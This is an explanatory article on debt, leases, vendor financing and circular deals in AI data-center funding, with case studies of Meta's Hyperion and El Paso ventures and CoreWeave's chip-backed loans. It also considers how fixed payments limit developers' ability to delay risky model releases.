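# Debt, vendor financing and circular deals in AI infrastructure funding

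## How AI data centers are paid for, and what fixed payments do to room for delay

AI infrastructure funding pays for building and equipping data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. For years most of the money came from the profits of a few large technology companies. In 2025 and 2026 a growing share came from borrowing, long leases, and AI chip makers, some of which invest in their own customers or promise to cover those customers' debts.

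The change matters for AI safety as well as for finance. Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) sometimes have reason to hold a model back, which usually costs money. Costly caution is a safety choice that costs money or takes time, such as delaying a release, withholding a model or moving computing power to safety work. For example, a developer might put off a launch for three months to fix a dangerous flaw and lose three months of sales. If it owes large sums to landlords and lenders each month, it may find the delay harder to afford. An opposing view is that lenders slow AI development down by refusing to fund plans that look too risky. Judging between these views requires knowing who owes what to whom.

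### What the money buys

A data center needs land and a large supply of electricity. Its building has cooling, wiring and backup power, and holds racks of servers. The most expensive components of AI servers are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once.

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) estimates, as a rule of thumb, that the physical structure accounts for one quarter of the cost of a new data center and the computing equipment for three quarters. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which provides banking services and research to central banks.

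These parts last for very different lengths of time. Land does not wear out, and buildings and grid connections can last for decades, though cooling systems and generators need replacing sooner. Chips account for about three quarters of the spending and lose their value fastest. Large technology companies have generally spread the cost of servers over about five or six years in their accounts, and a chip can lose its commercial value before it breaks because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

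Aldasoro and colleagues write that debt lets companies match their financing to the long economic life of data center assets. That is right for the building but doubtful for the chips. A developer with a 15-year lease on a site will probably have to fill it with new equipment two or three times, and a lender whose loan outlasts the chips ends up with a claim on old hardware.

### Ways to pay for it

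Suppose a company wants a data center that costs $4 billion, with $1 billion for the structure and $3 billion for the equipment.

A company can pay for a data center out of its own earnings. This creates no later payments, so the company can build less if the next year goes badly. The hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, long paid for most of their investment this way. Aldasoro and colleagues found that they carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies did.

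Their spending has caught up with their earnings, and in some cases passed them. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion of cash, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment (Moltzen, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*, 2026). That spending includes warehouses and vans as well as AI. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $9.1 billion. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis paper covered ten large technology companies from 2018 to early 2026 (summarized in EconoTimes, *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says*, 2026). In that sample, the builders' AI investment had almost reached their operating cash flow and they were relying more on debt, while the chipmakers still paid for their expansion themselves.

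Companies can also pay for data centers by selling new shares. Shareholders have no right to a fixed payment, so this also leaves room for a bad year, but the existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues thought selling new shares was a slow and costly way for the large companies to raise money, because AI share prices were volatile and investors would buy new stock only during short periods. A young developer without profits has fewer alternatives to selling shares.

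A company can also sell bonds, which are loans split into pieces for investors to buy. A bond issue would bring in the $4 billion at once, and the company would owe interest every year and the whole sum at the end. These are fixed obligations, payments that fall due whatever the payer earns. At 6 percent, $4 billion of bonds costs $240 million a year in interest, even if the data center is idle. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) counts more than $100 billion of bonds issued by hyperscalers in 2025, most with terms of over five years. For 2026, EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together.

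Loans and bonds often carry covenants, which are conditions that give the lender extra rights if the borrower breaches them. For example, a lender might require the borrower to keep a minimum cash balance of $500 million, and could demand early repayment if the balance dropped to $499 million.

A company that does not want to own a data center can lease a building and install its own chips, or it can rent computing power from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. A neocloud is a smaller company, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Long-term contracts for computing power are often take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. Rent and take-or-pay charges are fixed obligations, like interest, even though the customer has not borrowed anything.

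With project debt, the backers set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. An SPV for the $4 billion data center might take $800 million from its owners and borrow the other $3.2 billion. The owners' risk depends on recourse, the lender's right to be paid by the parent company and not only from the project or collateral. If the SPV stops paying and the site sells for $2 billion, lenders without recourse lose $1.2 billion, while those with full recourse can collect that amount from the parent company.

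A GPU-backed loan is secured on AI chips and usually on their rental contracts. A neocloud might borrow $1 billion to buy chips that a developer has agreed to rent for five years. If the neocloud stops paying, the lender can take the chips and collect the developer's rent.

Much of the money for projects comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies outside the public bond market. Aldasoro and colleagues put outstanding private loans to AI-related companies at over $200 billion, up from almost nothing, and estimated that they would reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The AI loans had an average interest margin of 6.2 percentage points and an average term of 4.7 years, compared with 6.1 points and 4.8 years for loans to other sectors. Lenders therefore seem to treat AI companies as ordinary risks, while stock investors expect exceptional profits from the same industry.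 Aldasoro and colleagues infer that either lenders underestimate the risk or shareholders overestimate the profits. Their sample also includes big-data and cloud companies, so the averages are a weak guide to any single large data center deal.

### Money from the supplier

Chip sellers may also use vendor financing, in which a seller lends to a customer, invests in it or guarantees its debts so that the customer can buy the seller's products. For example, a chipmaker might invest $1 billion in a developer that is short of cash for chips. If the developer then spends the $1 billion on that chipmaker's chips, this is a circular deal, in which money or credit that a supplier gives a customer comes back to the supplier as sales.

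Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed such deals in a speech on November 16, 2026. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), large cloud companies and graphics-chip producers hold more than $100 billion of shares in language-model developers and cloud start-ups, which use the money to buy or rent computing from those same investors. Barr called the stakes a relatively small part of the suppliers' balance sheets but essential to the recipients, which will eventually need revenue from paying customers to replace the suppliers' funding.

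A purchase that the seller paid for is poor evidence of what customers want, even though the sale is real and the developer might have bought the chips with funding from elsewhere. The European Central Bank makes this complaint in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which describes underlying demand as "hard to gauge".

Suppliers can help customers without spending cash at the start. One way is to give them a warrant, a right to buy a company's shares at a set price once stated conditions are met. For example, a chipmaker could let a customer buy a million of its shares at $1 each after the customer installs a certain number of chips. If the shares then trade at $100, the customer gains $99 million.

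Another is a guarantee, a promise by a third party to pay some or all of what is owed if the debtor or tenant does not. A landlord who wouldn't trust a start-up to pay rent of $50 million a month may sign the lease if a rich chipmaker guarantees the rent. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is later worth less than an agreed amount. If the agreed amount for a batch of chips is $1 billion after four years and they sell for $600 million, the guarantor pays $400 million. GPU makers give such guarantees to help AI companies borrow for chips, the Fed reported in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

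### Shadow borrowing

Deals often combine several of these devices. The BIS box, which gives its writers' own views, calls the result "shadow borrowing" and defines it as obligations "economically akin to debt" that are mostly kept off the company's balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes).

In the $4 billion data center example, a hyperscaler and some investment funds could set up an SPV. The funds provide most of the equity, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake. The SPV borrows the rest of the money from private credit funds and insurers, and builds the data center. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, and its rent pays the interest on the SPV's debt. It may also add a guarantee to reassure the lenders. Because the hyperscaler has a strong credit rating, the SPV can sometimes borrow nearly as cheaply as a strong company would.

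If the hyperscaler had sold bonds, its balance sheet would show $4 billion of new debt. Instead, it shows a small investment in the SPV and, for now, very little else, because a lease generally goes on the tenant's balance sheet only when the lease begins. The BIS describes this as exchanging a large upfront payment for many years of operating expense.

For a company that wants to postpone a product, leasing instead of borrowing makes less difference than the accounts suggest, because rent is due every month, as interest would have been. A lease can still be a lighter obligation than a bond, for instance if the tenant may leave after a few years or if the guarantee has a low cap. "Shadow borrowing" is therefore a good description of these deals in general, but how much debt a given company has really taken on depends on the contract.

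### The Federal Reserve's totals

The Fed devoted a section of its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026 to the AI buildout, for the first time in at least two years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that by October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Such debt made up about 31 percent of nonfinancial companies' investment-grade issuance (debt from borrowers that rating agencies think unlikely to default) in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. Outstanding public debt of this kind totaled more than $1.1 trillion.

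Even so, the $680 billion figure is incomplete. The Fed counted public offerings and Rule 144A securities, which companies can sell to large institutions without a full public registration, but it left out another class of private placement, according to EconoTimes. That class probably includes some of the borrowing by SPVs.

The best-known number in the report concerns seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. They have more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. Over $1 trillion of this is leases that they have signed but that have not begun, and over $2 trillion is take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. Their recorded debt is far smaller, around $800 billion. (EconoTimes has it above that level by the middle of 2026, while Lichtenberg quotes Barr as expecting it to get there before the end of the year.)

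The $3 trillion that the seven owe off their books is almost four times their recorded debt, but the Fed warned that the two sums are "not directly comparable". Recorded debt leaves out most future interest, while the $3 trillion adds up many years of payments at face value, without discounting the later ones. A rent of $100 million a year for 20 years counts as $2 billion, although about $1.15 billion set aside today at 6 percent interest would cover it.

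The label "guarantees and contracts" also hides how uneven the mixture is. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

| Commitment | Amount, mid-2026 | What makes it payable |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | The start of the lease |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Delivery, or the agreed date |
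| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion, at their caps | Another company's failure to pay, or a fall in an asset's value |

Guarantees therefore make up about 4 percent of the total. Including a guarantee of up to $105 billion that Nvidia signed in August 2026, after the period the filings cover, raises their share to about 7 percent. Nearly all the rest is the companies' own rent and orders. This includes $707 billion that Alphabet has promised to spend on supplies, energy and content, some of which may have little to do with data centers. The split is a good estimate but not exact, because the Fed did not publish the parts and Cape Fear Advisors' total is slightly higher than the roughly $3.07 trillion it reads off the Fed's chart.

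Two other central banks have figures of about $4 trillion, which measure different things. The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the large technology companies' books, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers includes their ordinary debt, according to EconoTimes.

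The Fed's seven companies do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so the totals describe those developers' landlords, suppliers and guarantors. Central banks collect these totals mainly to see how far losses could spread. A developer's room for delay depends on what it must pay each month, which is in its own contracts.

### Two developers and one delay

A company has financial slack when it can lose revenue for a time and still pay what it owes, by drawing on cash, borrowing or cutting costs. A firm with $1 billion in the bank, an unused loan facility and a hiring plan it can freeze has all three options. Fixed obligations reduce this slack.

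Two hypothetical developers, Flexible and Committed, each hold $3 billion in cash and bring in $3.0 billion a month in revenue. Each spends $2.0 billion a month on computing and $0.7 billion on everything else, which leaves $0.3 billion. Both then find a safety problem in a new model and delay its release, and each one's revenue falls to $2.1 billion a month as customers move to a rival. Flexible rents its computing on short terms and can cut that bill to $1.4 billion a month, but Committed has take-or-pay contracts and still owes the full $2.0 billion.

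| Per month during the delay | Flexible | Committed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Computing | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Other costs | $0.7 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Gain or loss | $0 | −$0.6 billion |
| How long $3 billion lasts | No limit | 5 months |

The general formula is:

months affordable = cash / (fixed payments + other costs − revenue during the delay)

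For Committed this gives 3.0 / (2.0 + 0.7 − 2.1) = 5. If the sum in the brackets is zero or less, the company covers its costs and cash does not limit the delay.

Small changes in the inputs change the five-month estimate considerably. If Committed's revenue fell only to $2.4 billion, its cash would last ten months, and if it fell to $1.8 billion, a little over three. A covenant that required it to keep $1 billion in the bank would leave $2 billion to spend, which would also last a little over three months. An unused credit line of $1.2 billion would extend the five months to seven, if the bank still let a company in trouble draw on it.

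The formula includes only payments due during the delay, not total debt. A company with $50 billion of bonds that mature in ten years can have more room for delay than one with $5 billion of rent due this year. The payment dates in the later deals therefore matter as much as the headline amounts.

Flexible would probably have paid more than the example's $2.0 billion for the same computing in good times, because short rentals usually cost more per hour than long commitments. Flexible also gives up 30 percent of its computing budget during the delay. Committed keeps all the capacity it is paying for and could use the idle part for safety research at little extra cost until its money runs out.

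These calculations show how long each company could afford to delay the model, but not how long it would choose to. Flexible could wait for years and might still release the model next week to keep up with a rival. Committed might use all five months and then ask its shareholders for more money if its directors thought the model dangerous enough. The calculations also can't show whether debt changes the decisions of the people in charge.

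## How Meta borrowed through a separate company for its Hyperion site

Meta is building a data center campus called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It will draw about two gigawatts of power, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm. The funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta will rent all of the buildings once they are finished.

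Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion when it announced the deal. That covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. If the BIS economists' rule of thumb holds and computing equipment makes up three quarters of a data center's cost, Hyperion's would cost about $80 billion more. The venture's lenders are therefore financing the part of the site that ages slowly, though its value still depends on whether anyone wants to run AI chips there.

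### Who put in the money

Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings to the venture. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. If the $7 billion bought 80 percent, the whole venture was worth $8.75 billion at the start and Meta's 20 percent was worth $1.75 billion. Meta's land and buildings must then have been worth about $4.75 billion, the sum of its stake and the cash it received. Meta valued the stake at $1.83 billion in its accounts at the end of 2025, which fits this estimate.

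Most of the money on Blue Owl's side is borrowed. Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* identifies the borrower as Beignet Investor, an SPV that holds part of Blue Owl's stake. Beignet issued $27.3 billion of bonds. CRE Daily's *AI Infrastructure Drives $2B Pimco Profit In Meta Debt Deal* reports that the financing also included $2.5 billion of equity, which makes the debt about eleven times the equity. The debt is larger than the construction budget, probably because interest on the bonds is due from the start and Meta pays no rent until 2029.

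Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, was the main named buyer of the bonds. BlackRock and several of its iShares funds also bought heavily. S&P Global Ratings rated the bonds A+, its fifth-highest grade (*Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*), a very good grade for a company with one unfinished site and no income.

Even so, IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion piece in a capital-markets trade magazine, says that Meta paid more to borrow this way than it would have on its own bonds. The Beignet bonds rose by about 10 points when trading began, so an investor who had paid $100 could sell for about $110. The gain across the whole issue was about $2.7 billion, and Pimco's paper profit alone was about $2 billion. Investors would evidently have accepted a lower interest rate.

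Such debt did not stay cheap after the early gain. By July 2026 the Beignet bonds, which fall due in 2049, yielded about 7.1 percent, judging by a comparison in Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). At that rate, $27.3 billion of new borrowing would cost about $1.9 billion a year in interest.

### The lease and the right to leave

Meta disclosed the terms of the leases in its quarterly report for the first three months of 2026. The leases begin in 2029 with an initial term of four years, and Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. Rent for the initial term is about $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

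Four years of rent would cover less than half the cost of building the campus, and the bonds run until 2049. Without further protection, bondholders would depend on Meta renewing its lease. Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that this guarantee was decisive in starting a bidding war among lenders.

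The agreed value, or threshold, starts at about $28 billion for the whole campus and falls over time. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions hold, it owes any shortfall below the threshold.

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus after four years, when the threshold stands at $27 billion. The site cost $27 billion and has lost a third of its value, so it is worth $18 billion. Meta owes $27 billion − $18 billion = $9 billion. If the threshold had already fallen to $24 billion, the payment would be $6 billion. With the threshold at $27 billion, other values give these results:

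| Value of the site when Meta leaves | Meta's payment |
|---|---|
| $30 billion | $0 |
| $24 billion | $3 billion |
| $18 billion | $9 billion |
| $9 billion | $18 billion |

Staying for the remaining 16 years would cost Meta about $49 billion at a constant rent. A $9 billion payment is about three years' rent, so Meta could save a lot by leaving, even after a sharp fall in value. Each property also has its own lease and threshold, so Meta could give up one building and keep the others.

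Meta is most likely to want to leave if demand for AI computing disappoints, and other companies would probably want less of it then too. The site would be worth little, so Meta would owe the most under the guarantee. If Meta left for its own reasons while other companies still badly needed space, it might pay nothing.

Meta can use its right to leave the lease to shrink its computing over several years, for example if it decided in 2032 to train fewer large models. The right does little to help if Meta wants to delay a model by three months, because it must pay the rent throughout each four-year term.

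### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

US accounting rules class the venture as a variable interest entity, which is roughly a company whose share ownership does not determine who controls it or who bears its losses. A company must include such an entity in its own accounts if it both has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic results and is exposed to losses or gains that could be significant to the entity.

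Meta's guarantee alone exposes it to large losses, so whether it must include the venture in its accounts depends on whether it has power over the venture's most important decisions. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. But it says the most important decisions are about finding new tenants and selling buildings if it leaves, and that it does not control those. It therefore concluded that it did not have to include the venture.

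At the end of March 2026, the only part of the arrangement on Meta's balance sheet was its $2.37 billion stake in the venture. Meta recorded no liability for its guarantee, because companies do so only when they think a payment is probable, and Meta does not. The rent will appear when the leases begin in 2029. Under the usual rules, a tenant records rent for the period it has committed to, plus any renewals it is reasonably certain to make. Because the first term is four years, Meta may record less than $12 billion, even though it could occupy the campus for 20 years.

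Meta disclosed in a note in its filing that its maximum possible loss on the venture was $45.99 billion. That total includes its stake, rent for the first lease term, its remaining share of the building costs and the full guarantee threshold.

EY, Meta's auditor, accepted this treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter. Auditors use that label for especially difficult judgments, and it does not mean they object to the accounts. IFR asks, "how can something be off-balance sheet while being so clearly on risk?" It adds that Meta did not need the help because it had little debt for its size, and that the deal brought scrutiny and a higher interest rate for no good reason.

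Moody's, a rival of S&P, did not rate the bonds. In February 2026 it warned that hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture" of what the companies owe, and referred to the Hyperion deal.

Both sides have a point. The accounting treatment depends on who controls the venture, and Meta's position on that is defensible. But bondholders need to know who will pay if things go wrong, and for most of the life of the bonds that is largely Meta. The threshold of about $28 billion is slightly more than the $27.3 billion of debt, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

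To judge Meta's financial slack, it makes sense to count the $12.31 billion of rent in full, spread over the years when it falls due, and to treat the guarantee as a payment Meta owes only if it leaves and the site has lost value. The $2.37 billion figure is too low because it leaves out rent that Meta has firmly promised to pay. Using $45.99 billion would be reasonable only if Meta were expected to leave when the threshold is at its highest, with the campus then worth nothing.

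Hyperion is a small part of the leases that are not yet on Meta's balance sheet. At the end of March 2026, these leases totaled $182.88 billion, about three times the $58.75 billion of bonds that Meta recorded as long-term debt. The leases start at dates up to 2036, and some last 30 years.

The total leaves out renewals that Meta will probably make but has not promised. If Meta stays at Hyperion for 20 years at the same rent, it will pay about $62 billion, five times the first-term figure.

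### El Paso and CleanSpark

In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture with BlackRock that copied the Hyperion deal for a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, with a development cost of about $14 billion. BlackRock's funds own 80 percent. The leases again run for four years at first and up to 20 in all, and the guarantee threshold starts at about $13 billion, again just above the planned debt of $12.5 billion. Within the previous five months, IFR had doubted that other companies could copy the Hyperion deal, since another auditor might judge such a close case differently.

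Investors were less eager this time. The borrower, an SPV called Sopaipilla Investor, had to offer a yield of 7.534 percent on investment-grade bonds, a level Advisor Perspectives describes as more common in junk bonds (debt from borrowers that rating agencies think more likely to default). Orders reached $20 billion, or 1.6 times the amount on sale, while the average bond sale in 2026 had drawn close to four times. Technology companies had sold so much debt that buyers could take on little more. The high yield still attracted enough buyers, and the bonds rose in early trading.

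In September 2026 CleanSpark, a weaker borrower that develops data centers and has a background in cryptocurrency, tried to borrow. Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* describes its 20-year lease with a large technology company for a site in Sandersville, Georgia. The law firm does not name the tenant, which is evidently Meta. The rent totals $6.6 billion, an average of $330 million a year, and CleanSpark is due to start handing over space in the last quarter of 2027.

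CleanSpark (2026) announced on September 18 that it had priced $2.276 billion of secured notes. The five-year notes sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar to yield 8.25 percent, according to Eastmoney's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026), which calls them the first junk bonds linked to Meta.

| | Hyperion | El Paso | CleanSpark's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.55 billion | $2.276 billion |
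| Yield | About 7.1% (July 2026) | 7.534% (at sale) | 8.25% (at sale) |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| Owner of the site | Blue Owl's funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock's funds 80%, Meta 20% | CleanSpark |

The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that CleanSpark had to give investors "big concessions" to get the money, and describes the deal as one of the clearest signs that bond markets were getting tougher on lower-rated borrowers. Investors still placed about $10 billion of orders, more than four times the amount on sale, which is consistent with the concessions because generous terms attract orders. Lenders had plenty of money for a data center with Meta as its tenant, but they wanted to be paid well for lending it.

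CleanSpark also carries a risk that Meta does not. Its notes fall due in 2031, when most of the 20-year lease will remain, and it will probably have to borrow again to repay them. If lenders are nervous that year, CleanSpark could be in trouble even if its tenant has paid every month.

### A tenant with other income

Meta is a frontier developer, but it does not depend on selling access to AI models. Advertising brought in $55.0 billion of its $56.3 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, when it launched what it calls its first frontier model, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion. At that rate, a year's rent on Hyperion is less than five days' revenue. Meta also held about $81 billion in unrestricted cash and securities at the end of March, nearly three times the full guarantee threshold. If it held back a model for safety reasons, it could still easily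 pay for Hyperion.

Meta's financial slack is limited, though most of the pressure on it comes from outside Hyperion. Operating income in the third quarter fell 37 percent from a year earlier, to $13.0 billion. On October 21 a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a privacy case, which Meta plans to appeal. Interest on the penalty is 15 percent, or $3.75 billion a year, more than Hyperion's annual rent. Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, also finds $454.52 billion of non-cancelable commitments in Meta's accounts for September, most of them for AI infrastructure. The March filing listed $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts, excluding leases that had not begun. If both numbers cover the same things, the total nearly doubled in six months, and it could become too large even if Meta can afford each data center individually.

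In exchange for the right to walk away from Hyperion, Meta gave up most of the ownership, accepted financing that cost more than its own bonds, and took on the risk that the site loses value through a guarantee. These terms also kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet, so they do not show how much the flexibility alone was worth to the company. Meta's announcement describes the guarantee as a low-cost way to balance the short lease.

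Bondholders accepted a four-year lease because they trusted Meta to pay up to $28 billion if it left. Few other developers could get those terms. Lenders would have little reason to believe the same guarantee from a start-up that depends on its investors' money, so the companies that most need a way out of a long lease are likely to have the most trouble getting one.

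## Loans secured on AI chips at CoreWeave and xAI

CoreWeave, a neocloud based in New Jersey, borrows against its AI chips, whereas the Hyperion bonds pay for buildings but not chips. Between July 2023 and August 2026, CoreWeave arranged seven chip-backed loans with a combined limit of $29.7 billion. It repays them from the rent that AI developers and other customers pay for the chips. A developer that wants to use less computing for a while may therefore have to negotiate with a supplier that has to make loan payments on a fixed schedule.

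### From a rental contract to a loan

CoreWeave usually signs a customer before it borrows. Customers with committed contracts brought in 98 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. After signing such a contract, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to own the chips and take out the loan.

CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the terms of one such loan, a $3.1 billion delayed-draw term loan from May 2026 called DDTL 5.0. The lenders commit the full amount at the start, and CoreWeave draws it in parts as it buys equipment. It pays a fee of 0.5 percent a year on the undrawn amount.

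*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared all seven agreements and found that lenders finance between 60 and 90 percent of the equipment's cost. At 70 percent, the parent company must contribute $300 million toward $1 billion of equipment.

The lenders' collateral is nearly everything the subsidiary owns, plus the shares in the subsidiary itself. If it defaults, they can take over a working business with chips in place and customers paying rent, which is worth more than the used servers alone.

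The rent goes into an account for that deal. With loans of this type, the money usually pays running costs such as electricity first, then interest, then principal, and then refills a cash reserve. The parent gets what is left if the subsidiary has met its covenants. Cape Fear Advisors confirm that each CoreWeave deal's cash pays its own loan first. The reserve on one loan, DDTL 4.0, must cover about three months of interest, principal and operating costs.

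CoreWeave also guarantees most of the loans without a cap, so the lenders can seek repayment from the parent company if the rent falls short. The exceptions are DDTL 4.0 and one of the two borrowers under DDTL 3.0.

The main covenant in DDTL 5.0 requires a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35. The ratio is the cash left after running costs divided by the interest and principal due, so if the subsidiary owes $100 million in a period, that cash must be at least $135 million. Other covenants limit new borrowing, dividends and asset sales. Serious trouble with an important customer contract can also count as a default, even if the subsidiary has made every payment.

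CoreWeave repays DDTL 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 in quarterly installments. Under DDTL 2.0 and 2.1, each installment must be large enough to keep expected contract income at 1.40 times the remaining debt payments, or to keep the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, whichever requires the larger payment. CoreWeave repays the other four loans, DDTL 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5, in monthly installments on a schedule fixed at signing.

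Under DDTL 2.1, if CoreWeave and a customer shorten a contract or lower its price, CoreWeave's loan installments stay at least as high as the original contract implied, unless the lenders agree to less. If a developer asked to halve its computing for six months while it fixed a dangerous model, CoreWeave could agree, but it would collect less rent and owe its lenders the same amount. It would probably refuse or ask for payment in return.

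### Why the interest rates fell

The table lists the seven loans. The effective rates, which include fees as well as interest, are as of the end of March 2026 and come from CoreWeave (2026). SOFR, the secured overnight financing rate, is a benchmark for short-term borrowing in dollars.

| Loan | Signed | Maximum size | Interest | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% effective | Not investment grade |
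| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 11% effective | Not investment grade |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4.00%; 9% effective | Not investment grade |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | $3.0 billion | SOFR + 4.25%; 9% effective | Not investment grade |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed; 7% effective | A3 / A (low) |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.50% | Ba2 / BB+ |
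| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50% | Ba2 / BB+ |

The first four loans have no letter grade in the table because CoreWeave described DDTL 4.0 as the first loan of this type to reach investment grade.

The effective rate fell by more than half from the first loan to the fifth. A general fall in interest rates can't explain much of this, since all five figures are for the same date. CoreWeave attributes the drop to lenders' growing confidence in its business. That may be part of the reason, but the customer behind each loan seems to matter more.

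DDTL 4.0 is the cheapest of the seven loans, even though its lenders gave up nearly all recourse to CoreWeave. They were in effect lending to Meta, because Meta's contracts with CoreWeave back the loan. Those contracts are worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the size of the loan, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026).

DDTL 2.0 has separate terms for customers with and without investment-grade ratings. Lenders financed 90 percent of the equipment for customers with those ratings, while for customers without them they financed 60 percent and charged SOFR plus 13 percentage points.

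Rates then rose again in 2026 as CoreWeave borrowed against weaker contracts. DDTL 5.0 pays for equipment for two large customers without investment-grade ratings. The rate on DDTL 5.5 was another percentage point higher, and its customer contracts last about three years on average, while the loan lasts about five. The two loans have the same ratings, so the extra point roughly measures what lenders charge for the risk that customers don't renew, although the customers also differ and credit conditions changed between May and August.

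### A five-year loan on aging chips

Suppose a subsidiary buys chips for $1 billion, borrows $800 million of the price, and repays $160 million of principal a year for five years. The table compares the remaining debt with the value of the chips if they lose value evenly over three, four or six years.

| End of year | Loan still owed | Value if chips last 3 years | Value if chips last 4 years | Value if chips last 6 years |
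|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| 1 | $640 million | $667 million | $750 million | $833 million |
| 2 | $480 million | $333 million | $500 million | $667 million |
| 3 | $320 million | $0 | $250 million | $500 million |
| 4 | $160 million | $0 | $0 | $333 million |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $167 million |

If the chips last L years, the loan exceeds their value after

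t = 200 / (1,000/L − 160) years.

The value of three-year chips falls below the remaining debt after 1.15 years, or about 14 months. For four-year chips, this happens after 2.2 years, or about 27 months. For six-year chips, the formula gives 30 years, long after the loan has ended, so the chips are worth more than the debt throughout the loan.

With a larger down payment, it takes much longer for the chips to be worth less than the debt. For three-year chips, this happens after about 8 months with a $900 million loan and about 22 months with a $600 million loan. It would happen sooner if actual prices fall fastest just after a new generation of chips goes on sale, as they may.

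If the chips are worth less than the loan balance, this does no harm while the customer pays. Rent from a reliable customer on a five-year contract can pay off the loan even if the chips end up worthless. At 9 percent interest, the first year's loan payments come to $232 million, so a coverage ratio of 1.35 would require $313 million of rent after running costs.

If the contract lasts only three years, as under DDTL 5.5, the borrower in this example still owes $320 million when it ends. If the chips have a six-year useful life, they are worth $500 million at that point, which covers the debt. If their useful life is only three years, nobody wants to buy them, and the lenders depend on someone renting them or on CoreWeave's guarantee. CoreWeave leaves the repayment schedules out of its public filings, so the actual balance may fall faster or slower than in this example.

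### How long the chips stay useful

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two or three years. He accused large technology companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over five or six years. Spreading $1 billion of chips over six years gives an annual expense of $167 million, compared with $333 million over three years, although the cash spent is the same.

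Nvidia and Amazon, neither of which wants to alarm lenders, have given some support to the view that AI chips lose value quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once the company's Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, nobody would take the previous generation for free. Amazon had already shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

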